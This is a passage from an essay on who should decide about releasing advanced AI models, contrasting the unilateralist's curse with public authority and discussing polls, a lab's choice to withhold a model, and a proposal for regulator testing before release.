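Americans also disagree about who should make such decisions. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, only 23% chose the most popular answer, a federal agency like the one that regulates drugs. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, and 20% were unsure. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to decide on the development of advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth.

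If the wording can change the result this much, a poll is weak evidence about whether a pause would do good. But people may be entitled to a say even if they know little about AI, so their answers can still matter for moral reasons.

### Avoiding the curse and having authority

A decision procedure can avoid the unilateralist's curse without having authority over people, or the reverse. It avoids the curse if it has no bias towards acting or blocking, and it has authority over people if they have good reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree.

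Suppose five labs agree that their tallest chief executive will decide whether to publish an AI model's weights. In the basic model of the curse, this removes the group's bias toward publishing. But if criminals then use the weights to attack a hospital, its patients can reasonably ask what right the labs had to take that risk. A majority vote among the five would usually produce a better decision, but it would give the patients no more say.

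Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, however sensible, also had no public authority behind it. That would have mattered more if the company had published the weights, because publishing would have exposed other people to a danger they had not accepted, whereas withholding the product denied them a benefit.

A decision with authority can still be mistaken. If most voters misunderstand a technology, a fair referendum can produce a worse result than a single expert would. People who lose the vote may still have reason to respect the result, particularly if they can campaign to reverse it.

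The US government's order against Anthropic may have failed in both ways, since foreign users had no say in it and it may have prevented little harm.

Just Security proposes that the law set limits in advance and that a regulator test each model before its general release. The regulator could block any model that crossed those limits. Elected representatives would decide how much risk was acceptable, which is largely a question of values, and the regulator's experts would judge whether a model exceeded that level.

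This would give the public a say without asking voters to interpret test results. But the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. A lab could still decide alone whether to use a model for its own research, and citizens of other countries would have no say in the limits.
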